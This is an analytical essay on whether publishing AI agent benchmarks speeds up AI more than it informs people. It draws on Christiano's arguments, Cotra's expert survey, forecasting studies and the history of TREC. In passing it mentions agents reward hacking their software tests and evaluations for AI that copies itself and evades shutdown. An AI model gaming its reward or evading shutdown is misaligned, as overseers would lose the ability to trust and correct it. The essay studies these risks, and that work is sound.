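Christiano wrote his essay in mid-2023, at the request of ARC Evals, to explain why he favoured publishing more. He presented it as an outline of his view and said it was not a complete or convincing argument. He defended sharing tasks, scores and descriptions of agents' strengths and weaknesses, as well as small improvements in agent design when these are hard to separate from the results.

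He thought the benefit was large. He believed that most of the risk over the next few years comes from the possibility that AI takes humanity by surprise, and that realistic gains in understanding could cut risk "by tens of percent". He offered no calculation for this estimate and said the effect was hard to quantify.

He then gave several reasons for thinking the harm is small. One is that outsiders learn more from published results than developers do, because people who work with language models every day already have a strong intuitive sense of what the models can do. This is plausible for legislators and officials, but investors are outsiders too, and Sequoia's partners learned something useful from METR's graph. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* argues that such information is currently more useful to AI companies, their investors and their suppliers than to the public, who can see what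 AI does by using it. The essay concedes that governments also seem to learn from the graph.

A commenter on that essay objected that METR published the graph in March 2025, too late to have affected any model up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This objection doesn't cover later models. A METR researcher, speaking personally, gave a better reply in another discussion, saying that companies already believed in self-improving AI and were aiming for it, while the public did not. If the graph mainly encouraged investment in such AI, the researcher argued, companies would be asking METR how to make their models more agentic and setting time-horizon targets in their roadmaps. The researcher saw neither sign and took this as evidence that the harm was modest. But the graph could influence investment decisions without producing either sign.

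Christiano's next reason is that extra enthusiasm has diminishing returns. The people most excited about AI were already pushing so hard that they were running short of other things, including computing power, investment and trained scientists. He thought policy responds more strongly to clarity and consensus. The weak point in this argument is that a graph could persuade new investors to put money in, which would ease one of the shortages that were supposed to limit its effect.

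He also thought that progress had come mainly from making models bigger and more efficient, and depended little on researchers knowing the models' weaknesses in detail. If so, benchmarks would be relatively unimportant as targets. His account fairly describes the period up to GPT-4, but it fits agents less well, because a better interface, and later training on SWE-bench-style tasks, raised their scores substantially.

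Overall, Christiano made what he called a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times larger than the harms of acceleration.

### The overhang and the break-even sum

Christiano also argued that improving agents earlier would make later progress slower. If companies spend billions of dollars on larger models and only millions on turning them into agents, the models have a good deal of unused potential, which he called an "overhang". A small investment in agents could suddenly release it, a situation he compared to dry tinder. He expected investment to surge as commercial rewards grew, with developers making all the easy improvements at once. Making some of those improvements earlier would leave fewer to make when the money arrives.

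He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now through better agents would slow it by half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 of a day. He also guessed that an extra day later, when AI systems are very powerful, is worth about twice as much as a day now, "and in many cases much more", because by then many more people would be working on the risks, they could study real failures in the laboratory, and governments would be paying attention.

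These guesses can be combined in a formula. If a day lost now counts as a loss of 1, and *c* days come back later, each worth *v*, the net result is *cv* − 1. The trade breaks even when *c* = 1/*v*.

| Days regained later per day lost now (*c*) | Value regained if *v* = 2 | Net result | *v* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | impossible |
| 0.5 (Christiano's guess) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
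| 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.8 | about 1.1 |

Christiano's two central guesses cancel exactly. At the bottom of his range, the whole day is lost, however valuable later time is. At the top, speeding up agents would be worth doing for its own sake. He once wrote that giving up a day now for half a day later would probably be a good trade, which requires *v* to be above 2. Elsewhere he called himself ambivalent, which fits his numbers better, and said he would hesitate to speed up agents deliberately to improve safety.

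His case for sharing information rests mainly on the value of understanding, so it does not need the trade to be favourable. But the ratio of between 5 and 10 already includes some discount for time regained later, and he did not say how much. A reader who rejects the overhang argument should remove that discount. If it had cancelled half the harm from acceleration, the ratio falls to between 2.5 and 5, and the benefits of sharing still easily outweigh the harm. If it had cancelled 80%, the ratio falls to between 1 and 2. At 90%, it falls to between 0.5 and 1, and sharing does net harm or at best breaks even.

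Several objections concern the size of *c*. One reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that early work on agents uses up easy improvements but also teaches developers how to build better agents with the next model. Christiano had seen others argue that momentum makes early acceleration compound. He thought that both theory and the previous ten years of AI suggested the opposite, but did not give the evidence.

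Christiano noted in a footnote that *c* cannot be high everywhere. If every kind of AI progress moved forward by one day, powerful AI would arrive one day sooner, so *c* has to average zero across all of them. It should be above zero in neglected areas, where later investment can easily grow, and below zero in well-funded ones. So *c* for agents should have fallen as companies invested heavily in them. Coding agents were neglected in mid-2023, but by 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code was a major product. The overhang argument therefore supports the grants of 2023 better than those of 2025. Observers still disagree about how much potential remains unused. In one debate after the release of GPT-5, one participant guessed that the overhang had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, while another thought people consistently underestimated it.

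Another reader noticed that the calculation assumes the next jump in capability will not be catastrophic. If it is, the regained days are worth nothing. With a 10% chance of catastrophe before those days arrive, Christiano's central guesses give a net loss of a tenth of a day for each day of speed-up (0.9 × 0.5 × 2 − 1 = −0.1).

There is also a case for putting *v* well above 2. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Robert Wiblin and Cotra discuss a "crunch time" in which AI automates much of AI research and could also help solve safety problems. An extra month at that stage might be worth many months now. But competitive pressure might lead companies to spend that month making AI more capable.

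### Habryka's forecast

Christiano also thought that progress on language-model agents was good for safety in itself. In the agents he had in mind, a scaffold breaks a task into steps that humans understand and passes the results along in plain language, so people can read what the agent is doing. Such an agent can also reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model, and he thought weaker models were less likely to deceive their makers.

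Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that developers would keep building agents like Auto-GPT, an early program that gave a language model a goal and let it plan its own steps. He wrote that Auto-GPT did not work. He expected developers to turn to end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts whole tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. They would train agents in complicated, game-like environments, and the resulting agents would be hard to inspect or control. He considered this among the worst ways for AI to develop, but he still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall.

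In reply, Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked. He expected a widening gap between a model's immediate answers and what it could do with step-by-step reasoning and tools. He thought that even models trained end to end would keep using reasoning steps and tools that humans could understand.

By 2026, Habryka had proved right about the training method. Developers train agents on large numbers of automatically scored tasks, and xAI reportedly used about as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on its initial training. This training made a large difference. Christiano was mostly right about what agents would look like. Leading agents write out their reasoning before they act and use ordinary tools such as command lines and web browsers, and Claude Code hands subtasks to other agents.

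The outward form preserves less of the safety advantage than he hoped. He had argued that the kind of agent he described needed no measurable goal and so had little opportunity for "reward hacking", in which a system earns its reward without doing what its makers wanted. But an agent trained to make software tests pass does have a measurable goal.

Habryka's forecast also affects which routes to acceleration matter most. If agents had improved mainly through better scaffolds, developers would have had little use for benchmark tasks as training environments. Christiano thought the dispute had little bearing on his main argument, and another commenter agreed that a reader could reject his optimism about agents and still favour publishing results. That holds for the benefits of publishing, but with the rise of reinforcement learning, some published benchmarks can speed up agents more than Christiano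 allowed for in 2023.

### What would have happened anyway

One commenter on Christiano's essay thought the first question should be whether somebody would have done the same thing anyway. The commenter's example was ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT that a user had instructed to destroy humanity. If people are bound to try such a thing soon, the commenter reasoned, it is better for evaluators to try it first, carefully and in a controlled setting. But building a better version than anyone would otherwise have tried, or building it much sooner, is probably a bad idea. The commenter admitted that nobody can tell in advance exactly what others will try.

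Christiano thought most of the relevant ideas were close to inevitable. Chain of thought, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers, appeared independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release. Different people had also independently developed tools like Auto-GPT before such tools worked well.

Auto-GPT's creator told ARC Evals that he had drawn inspiration from a description of ARC Evals' tests in the safety document OpenAI published with GPT-4. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* concedes that the possibility of advancing agents "is not merely hypothetical". It adds that a similar project would probably have emerged soon anyway, since the agent-building toolkit LangChain came earlier and independently. LangChain is good evidence that tools for building agents were on their way, but weaker evidence that an equally popular agent would have appeared that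 same month. A difference of weeks would matter little, but nobody has measured how large the difference was.

Secrecy also has a downside. Another commenter observed that Auto-GPT and its imitators had surprised many people concerned about AI risk, though some safety researchers had seen them coming. Developers discuss their progress freely with each other, so a rule of silence among safety researchers may mainly leave those researchers uninformed.

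### Measuring well means building well

A good test has to show the most an agent can do. METR (2024) advises evaluators who have several versions of a model or scaffold to use the one that performs best. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that tests with restricted computing budgets can lead decision-makers to underestimate agents, and that the underestimate may grow as models improve.

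One critic argues that this leaves METR and similar groups with a dilemma. Either their agents are weaker than the best that others could build, and the results create unwarranted confidence, or the evaluators are competing in public to make agents stronger. METR's *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, written when the organisation was still ARC Evals, accepts part of this argument, acknowledging that publishing the team's methods in full could make harmful capabilities easier to develop.

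The usual reply is that evaluators add little to what companies do. METR worked hard to improve its agents on its own tasks, and in its own tests they beat many of the commercial scaffolds of the time. But a participant in the same debate argued that this work had improved performance less than waiting six months for companies to train better models would have. He noted that on SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4 scored about 67% with only a command line and 74% with a better scaffold. METR also says in its guidance that it expects companies to have significantly better agents than the baseline ones it supplies.

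This reply works best for programming, where companies have already trained their models heavily. When Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop, the company concluded that many of Claude's mistakes very likely came from a lack of scaffolding, such as more careful prompts and easier-to-use business tools. On such messy work, an evaluator's improvements could make the test significantly more accurate and the agent significantly more capable. The dilemma therefore applies more strongly to Open Philanthropy's grants for tests of professional work than the SWE-bench figures suggest.

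Evaluators can avoid part of the dilemma by building a strong agent and publishing only its results. ARC Evals did roughly this in 2023. It removed full transcripts and detailed accounts of its agents' strengths and weaknesses from its report, but let safety researchers request access to them. ARC Evals guessed that fuller publication would reduce risk overall, but it withheld the material because some reviewers of the draft had serious concerns. As with private benchmarks, this makes the results harder for sceptics to check.

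Christiano and ARC Evals believed that most of the people concerned would support publishing more. Christiano treated this as a condition for going ahead, since he thought small groups should not act alone against the consensus view of a risk. He assumed that most AI safety researchers agreed with him. ARC Evals called its claim a best guess and said that someone could establish it more carefully.

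## Surveys of experts: whether to fund the benchmarks, and whether results change minds

Christiano and ARC Evals had guessed that most people working on AI risk would support publishing more about what AI systems can do. Before launching the benchmark request, Cotra sent a survey on this question to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for years on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Responses were due by 8 September 2023, two months before the request opened. She said she wanted to find out whether going ahead would mean falling prey to "the unilateralist's curse".

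### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who can each take some action alone. All of them want the best for everyone, but each has to estimate how much good the action would do, and some estimate too high and others too low. If the action is harmful, it takes only one person who wrongly thinks it would do good to bring it about. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who thought a few would do little harm, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

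In the paper's model, each person's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, one person has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action to be good. The chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − 0.84^*N*, which is about 50% for four people and 82% for ten. The harm comes from letting the highest estimate decide, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

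As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position would act alone less often, by enough to cancel the bias. They can pool their evidence first, or take into account that others who could have acted chose not to. In one version of the model, a member of a group of four should act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. A reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support the principle.

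The worry applied to Cotra's plan because many organisations could fund an agent benchmark, and nobody can take one back once it is public. Her criterion was whether a majority of informed people would want to stop the plan, so the decision depended on the middle opinion rather than the most optimistic one. Giving each person a veto would have caused the reverse error, which the paper also covers, because the most pessimistic person could then block a good project.

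### Thirty replies

Cotra's email linked to a one-page summary of risks and benefits and a four-page description of the grants she had in mind. She expected the benchmarks to speed up agents, but thought two benefits outweighed this. The benchmarks could convince people that powerful AI was near, if that was true, and could make it possible to tie precautions to measured capabilities.

Thirty people (64%) replied. She first asked for their instinct "before deep thought or deference to other people". Sixteen liked the idea, 11 felt torn, and the other three either disliked it or had no strong instinct.

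Cotra then asked the 30 respondents for their considered view of whether the request would be positive or negative, "ignoring opportunity cost". Eleven answered "positive", 14 "lean positive", four "no idea", one "lean negative" and none "negative". By her count, 29 of the 30 would not have voted to stop the programme.

Seventeen respondents let her publish their names, including Bostrom, the first author of the paper on the curse. Eight let her publish some of their answers, and four of those eight wrote out their reasons.

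Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, voted "positive" but wrote that he was not confident the programme would do more good than harm. He was only as confident as he ever is about AI strategy. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time.

Jonathan Uesato, an AI researcher, also voted "positive". He was even more confident about dangerous-capability evaluations, which he thought were more focused on safety, easier to interpret and less tied to improving AI in general. His reasoning fits the narrower request that Open Philanthropy issued in 2025 better than the one he was voting on.

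Habryka leaned in favor, provided the funding did not pay for large training runs. He thought it would be bad to fund a $5 million run that taught leading models to act in a large variety of game environments, but probably good to fund runs costing less than about $1 million. The final request partly addressed his concern by excluding projects whose main purpose was to build better agents. He did not consider that developers might later pay for large runs themselves and use published benchmark tasks in them.

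Soares answered "no idea". He doubted that anyone could act on a warning, and he saw a good chance that evaluations would create a false sense of security. He accepted that society needs to see what AI can do, and thought measurement could help or hurt, depending on how well researchers did it. He would have preferred that people work immediately on hard limits to AI capabilities instead. He wrote that evaluations could help set and enforce such limits, but he did not expect people to use them that way.

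Soares and Habryka were among the people most worried about faster AI progress, but neither opposed the programme. The one respondent who leaned against it did not publish a reason.

### Weak points in the design

Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 (53%) would still have been in favour, with 18 (38%) against.

All 47 people on Cotra's list already worked on reducing existential risk, so she did not hear from economists, agent developers outside the field or researchers who think the risk is exaggerated. Within the field, she tried to cover academics, staff of AI companies, policy specialists and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She invited respondents to name people or schools of thought she had missed, but none did. Some respondents were close to the project, including Christiano and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. Her email gave the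 work of ARC Evals as an example of what she wanted to fund, although she ruled out a grant to ARC Evals because she was married to Christiano.

One reader argued that an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had considerable influence over funding in the field and had chosen who received the survey. Her email began by saying that she wanted to launch the programme, and the answers were not anonymous. A respondent who hoped for a grant from Open Philanthropy had a reason to express support. This could have led some doubters to give lukewarm support, but it is unlikely to have hidden a majority against the programme.

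The answer options also don't show how sure people were. "Positive" meant that the respondent was about as confident as they ever get on disputed questions of AI strategy. Cotra wrote in a note that someone who never goes much above 55% on such questions should choose the strongest option when they are 55% confident. Eleven "positive" votes could therefore come from people who thought the programme only slightly more likely to help than to harm.

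By telling respondents to ignore opportunity cost, Cotra isolated the question that matters for the curse, which is whether an action does net harm. A funder also has to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Kokotajlo was about evenly split on that, which suggests that a survey about the best use of $25 million would have produced a less one-sided result.

Respondents voted on a draft that described a single request, which Cotra later split into the benchmark request and a much smaller companion request. The two carry different risks of acceleration, and nobody can tell from the votes how respondents would have judged the benchmark request alone.

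### What a majority can settle

By a rough estimate using the model of the curse, only about five of the 30 respondents would have favoured the programme if its true value had been −1 and their errors had been independent. Since 25 favoured it, either the programme was better than that or the respondents made the same mistakes.

The respondents may have made the same mistakes. Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument for trusting majorities, assumes that people are right more often than not and that their errors are unrelated. Twenty-five respondents rated the independence of their views at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, but they belonged to one small field and had read the same summary by the programme's author. Habryka noted that he had learned much of his thinking on the subject from one school of thought. If most of them shared Christiano's expectations about how agents would improve,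 they also underestimated end-to-end training, as he did.

Cotra did not ask anyone to estimate how much sooner powerful AI would arrive. A respondent could lean positive while expecting no acceleration, or while expecting several months of it and thinking the information was worth that. Cotra had told them all that she expected some acceleration, so their approval is not evidence that the effect is small. It does show that she was not overriding her own field, which is what she set out to check.

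Open Philanthropy staff had earlier concluded that neither expert surveys nor extrapolation from current progress could reliably predict breakthroughs in AI, according to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, a history of the organisation's turn towards AI safety.

### Two groups who could not persuade each other

The first benefit in Cotra's email, convincing people, depends on test results changing minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, had been investigating the same kind of disagreement.

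From June to October 2022 the institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters worked together to forecast various dangers and had incentives to share persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For the broader category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group changed the other's forecasts much. They often agreed about the next few years of AI progress but still disagreed about extinction, so agreement on capabilities did not produce agreement on danger.

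The institute followed this in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project funded by Open Philanthropy. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. Eleven "concerned" participants, many of them AI safety researchers and some recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff, were expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

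Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts, argued online and held about 35 moderated video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring.

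### Which test results would move them

The main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. The researchers and participants produced about 250 ideas. They spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of them and about an hour on each of four. Each participant estimated how likely an event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

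They used these figures to calculate how much the gap within each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant should shrink, on average, once both knew the answer. The table gives group medians for six events, and the last column gives the result for the median pair.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk of catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk of catastrophe if yes / if no | Expected effect on the gap |
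|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator such as METR finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1.0% / 0.10% | narrows 5.4% |
| A milestone in robotics | 20% | 25% / 20% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | narrows 2.8% |
| Computing power needed for a top benchmark score falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 32% / 23.1% | 2% | 0.30% / 0.10% | narrows 1.4% |
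| AI alone writes five published review articles and five top-ten apps | 20% | 21% / 21% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.10% | none |
| A milestone in programming | 65% | 25% / 16% | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% | widens 1.0% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | widens 1.6% |

The researchers measured how far learning each answer would change a person's estimate. By that measure, the programming and mathematics results had no value for the median sceptic, and learning them would, on average, have pushed the two sides slightly further apart. Programming and mathematics are among the abilities that agent benchmarks measure most easily. US economic growth above 4% a year, another supposed sign of powerful AI, would not have changed either side's estimate.

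The dangerous-capability evaluation was the most useful question for 49 of the 121 pairs, more than any other question, counting both its quick and full versions. Even so, its expected effect was small. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the evaluator found dangerous capabilities, the gap would widen to about 30 points. If it did not, the gap would shrink to about 19. The expected narrowing, weighted by how likely the pair thought each outcome was, is about one point.

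Most of the convergence between the two sides would therefore come from agents failing the test. A positive finding would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten, but that sceptic thought the finding only 1% likely. A negative finding in 2030 would reassure concerned participants, because years of progress would have passed without the dangerous abilities appearing. This supports Open Philanthropy's preference for tests that are reassuring when agents fail them. A benchmark that agents saturate within a year or two cannot bring the sides together in this way.

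Participants also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some in the concerned group would have worried less, reasoning that evaluators who caught such abilities by 2030 must be doing their job. One sceptic suspected that a model might pass "only barely" and said people would respond by improving safeguards. A more realistic test could show whether a model had passed only barely, but not how people would respond.

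The two sides already agreed on much about AI's future capabilities, which is the biggest obstacle to the premise that benchmark results change minds. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed over what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. A benchmark of office work or programming has little bearing on either point.

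For both sceptics and concerned participants, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would watch superforecasters, while concerned participants would watch leading AI safety researchers. Test results might therefore influence people through a few readers they trust, even if most are unmoved at first.

The study is limited as evidence against the benchmark programme. It had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, and most of the forecasts took ten minutes. The researchers asked about catastrophe by 2100, whereas Open Philanthropy mainly hoped for agreement about what agents could do within a few years. The groups were far apart on some of these shorter-term questions, such as dangerous abilities (25% against 1% in the table), and a good test could show which side was right. In *Results from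 an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that forecasts tied to better benchmarks might make better cruxes than the ones it had found.

### Forecasts against actual scores

Benchmark scores are better at exposing bad forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal score in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide, an unsigned reference site, reports on a follow-up study from September 2025, which found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred. Cotra had described the same pattern in 2023, when scores on MMLU and MATH beat the forecasts.

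Open Philanthropy meant the companion request to produce more evidence of this sort. One of the request's grants paid for the panel of expert forecasters, but Open Philanthropy did not name who would run it. The Forecasting Research Institute is a plausible recipient, because Open Philanthropy cited the institute's tournament as a model in the request and thanked Ezra Karger, one of the institute's researchers. The institute now surveys a panel of experts on AI, but the request is not enough to confirm that this is the panel Open Philanthropy paid for.

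In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. If so, experts' forecasts were still too low after several years of published scores.

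## What earlier shared benchmarks did for their fields

Cotra's respondents were judging a programme that had not started, but shared tests have a much longer record in other fields. In some of those fields, the organisers wanted the tests to speed up the technology. The US government used them for this purpose from the late 1980s, first in speech recognition and then in text retrieval.

### The common task method

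By the mid-1980s funders had grown tired of AI research. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of the field, describes rival camps that received huge grants with little oversight and did not live up to their early promises. From 1987 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, organised most of its speech and language research around "common tasks", well-defined problems on which it measured every team in the same way. The linguist Mark Liberman recalled in a 2011 abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) that this began as "an attempt to ensure against fraud".

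A common task runs in cycles. The organiser picks a problem, such as transcribing news broadcasts, chooses a measure of success and gives every team the same data for developing its system. It then hands out material the teams have not seen, which in a 1998 speech recognition test was three hours of randomly selected news stories. The teams return their systems' output, and the organiser scores every team's output by the same rule and announces the results. The teams then discuss their methods at a workshop, and the next round uses new material.

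*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces today's machine-learning benchmarks back to this framework. They keep most of its parts, including shared data, a fixed measure and a public ranking, but the test set is often no longer hidden. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, statisticians wanted test sets locked away, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. Teams can therefore check every small change against the test at any time, whereas DARPA's contractors had to wait for the next round. This lets teams improve their scores faster, but it also makes contamination of the kind OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified much more likely.

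Liberman suggested that the method's most important effects may have been to lower barriers to entry and to speed up communication between scientists. He and Charles Wayne, who worked at DARPA, later wrote a history of the language programmes. According to a summary by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), they credited the breakthroughs to common tasks, strong funding over many years, ever larger collections of data and rapidly growing computing power. Because all of these arrived together, readers can't tell from the history how much the tests contributed.

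### Putting a price on a benchmark

The most careful attempt to measure a benchmark programme's effect concerns the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started TREC in 1992 to improve software that finds documents relevant to a query. Until then, the largest test collection in common use had about 12,000 documents. TREC's first collection had about 750,000, plus a set of queries and human judgements of which documents were relevant to each query.

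NIST commissioned RTI International, a research institute, to estimate the programme's economic value. In *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) compared the years from 1991 to 2009 with a hypothetical history without TREC. They assumed that nothing similar would have replaced it, because they found nobody publicly discussing such a programme in the early 1990s, although they thought another government agency might eventually have created one.

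They first planned to ask researchers how much time and money TREC had saved them. Researchers struggled to answer, partly because many would have worked on something else without it. Rowe and colleagues therefore used contingent valuation, a method that economists apply to things without a market price, such as clean air. They asked each respondent whether TREC had contributed at least *Y* dollars of value to their organisation's research, where

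*Y* = (*M* + *N* × *R* × *V* × *P*) × *X*

*M* is a yearly membership fee for an organisation that supplies research data ($20,000 for academics, $200,000 for companies). *N* is the number of staff working on text retrieval, *R* is the share of them the respondent could speak for, *V* is the yearly cost of one worker (about $146,000), and *X* is the number of years the organisation had used TREC. *P* started at 50%. It rose to 70% if the respondent said yes and fell to 25% if they said no, and the question was repeated until the answer changed. A company with ten such researchers, all of whom the respondent could speak for, and ten years of use would have started at about $9.3 million.

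The survey drew 404 responses, but the estimates are based on the 93 from people at US organisations, 61 of whom worked at universities. Rowe and colleagues then extrapolated to organisations that had not replied, assuming they gained as much per dollar spent on relevant research as those that had.

| 1991–2009, in 2009 dollars | Organisations that replied | Extrapolated to the whole US field |
|---|---|---|
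| Benefits to researchers | $105.1 million | $153.0 million |
| Costs | $30.0 million | $30.0 million |
| Benefits, discounted at 7% a year | $53.3 million | $80.7 million |
| Costs, discounted at 7% a year | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
| Return per dollar | $3.35 | $5.07 |

The figures leave out any benefit to people who use search software, so the true return could be much higher. Other features of the design push the estimate up. The team recruited respondents through the mailing lists of TREC and a professional society for the field, and acknowledged that people who had benefited were more likely to answer. The opening bid can also influence the final answer, a known weakness of such bidding games. And if a similar programme would have appeared without TREC in, say, 1997, much of the benefit after that date would not be due to TREC.

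One of the survey's side questions gives a better idea of how much sooner better search arrived than the return of $3 to $5 does. Respondents estimated that better search engines let people find information on the web 215% faster in 2009 than in 1999, and on average they credited TREC with 32% of the improvement. If progress was steady, as Rowe and colleagues assumed, 32% of ten years' progress is about three years' worth, so without TREC, search engines in 2009 would have been about as good as the real ones were in 2006.

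That would be a large acceleration, but the estimate is very weak. Rowe and colleagues left these answers out of the return because they doubted that anyone could say so precisely how much progress came from one cause. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, also gave them a reason to think 32% is too high. He praised TREC for reviving research on text retrieval, but said its influence on web search had faded from the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the search companies. TREC therefore mattered less for most of the decade that respondents were asked about.

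There is firmer evidence that TREC's results reached commercial products. Eric Brewer based the search engine Inktomi on a formula that William Cooper, a Berkeley researcher, had published in a TREC paper. NIST quotes IBM as concluding that what it learned at TREC helped improve its products and services. TREC also seems to have drawn people into the field. In the survey, 67% of academics thought it had increased the number of graduate students, and 84% thought that taking part improved a student's job prospects. Critics of agent benchmarks expect them to have both effects, which TREC's organisers welcomed.

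TREC's competitions, called tracks, varied widely in influence. Of the 61 respondents who had used the original track on general document search, 77% called it very important to their research. Only 25 had used the track on spam, and 16% of them called it very important.

### Donoho on shared data, code and challenges

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the Stanford statistician David Donoho attributes the rapid progress of machine learning to three practices that matured together: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun, and holding "challenges", which are public contests with a fixed measure and a leaderboard. When a field has all three, a researcher can reproduce a rival's result within minutes, change something and submit a new score. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility". Critics of benchmarks worry about this mechanism, though Donoho himself rejects fears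 of an AI catastrophe.

He tests the idea by considering what happens when each practice is missing. Without a challenge, researchers share data and code but have no common task. Without shared data, as in much clinical research, nobody can compare results on the same cases. Without shared code, competitors see who won but cannot build on the winning method. This was true of the million-dollar Netflix Prize of 2009 and of some of DARPA's own contests, which let teams keep their methods secret.

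If Donoho is right, how a funder publishes a benchmark matters as much as whether it publishes one. SWE-bench came with public tasks and a public ranking, and SWE-agent added a strong agent that anyone could copy. Withholding the tasks or the best agent's code, as ARC Evals withheld its full transcripts, would break the chain Donoho describes. Today's leading AI companies can use what others publish while keeping their own methods private. That secrecy slows the field as a whole but does not necessarily slow the companies.

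Donoho supports his case with many examples but no measurements. He thinks machine learning could not have progressed as it did within a decade without these practices. But he also argues that methods other than deep learning would have improved in much the same way if companies had spent as much on them, including "billions of compute dollars". That gives money much of the credit, and he offers no way to separate its effect from that of the leaderboards.

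### Faster, or in a different direction

Koch and Peterson trace the history of AI from 1956 to 2021, using archives, computational analysis, and interviews with researchers, officials and technology executives. In the first of their three eras, symbolic AI, researchers pursued many theories of how to make machines think. The era of benchmarking began in 1987 and the era of deep learning in 2012. Koch and Peterson argue that AI's most dramatic progress came after researchers let outsiders set their goals, and "largely because" they did. Benchmarks gave quick, clear feedback on a narrow measure, usually predictive accuracy, whereas peer review weighs many values over years. Benchmarks also made it easier for newcomers to join the field.

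This compares the periods before and after, and computers were far faster in the later ones. Koch and Peterson themselves attribute deep learning's triumph to large datasets and better computing technology, which it was uniquely able to exploit, and deny that it reflected a major intellectual advance.

Koch and Peterson argue with more confidence that benchmarks changed the field's direction. They say the result was an "epistemic monoculture", in which researchers concentrated on ever-larger deep learning models and neglected other approaches. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms from several disciplines, cites their examples of methods that faded quickly after about 2014, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks. Researchers needed record scores to publish in prestigious venues, so in Koch and Peterson's words "the safest research choice becomes incrementally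 advancing proven methods".

A benchmark can move researchers from one problem to another without changing the field's overall pace. It can even slow progress in the long run if it keeps them away from a better method. Some of the text-retrieval researchers interviewed for the TREC study said that without TREC their organisations would have taken different research paths, which is a claim about direction rather than speed. A change in direction can still matter for safety. Koch and Peterson note that larger models are harder to interpret, so a test that favours them may make AI more dangerous without bringing it sooner. They also name safety as one of the values besides accuracy that formal evaluation can reward, so a funder could use benchmarks to steer research towards safer systems.

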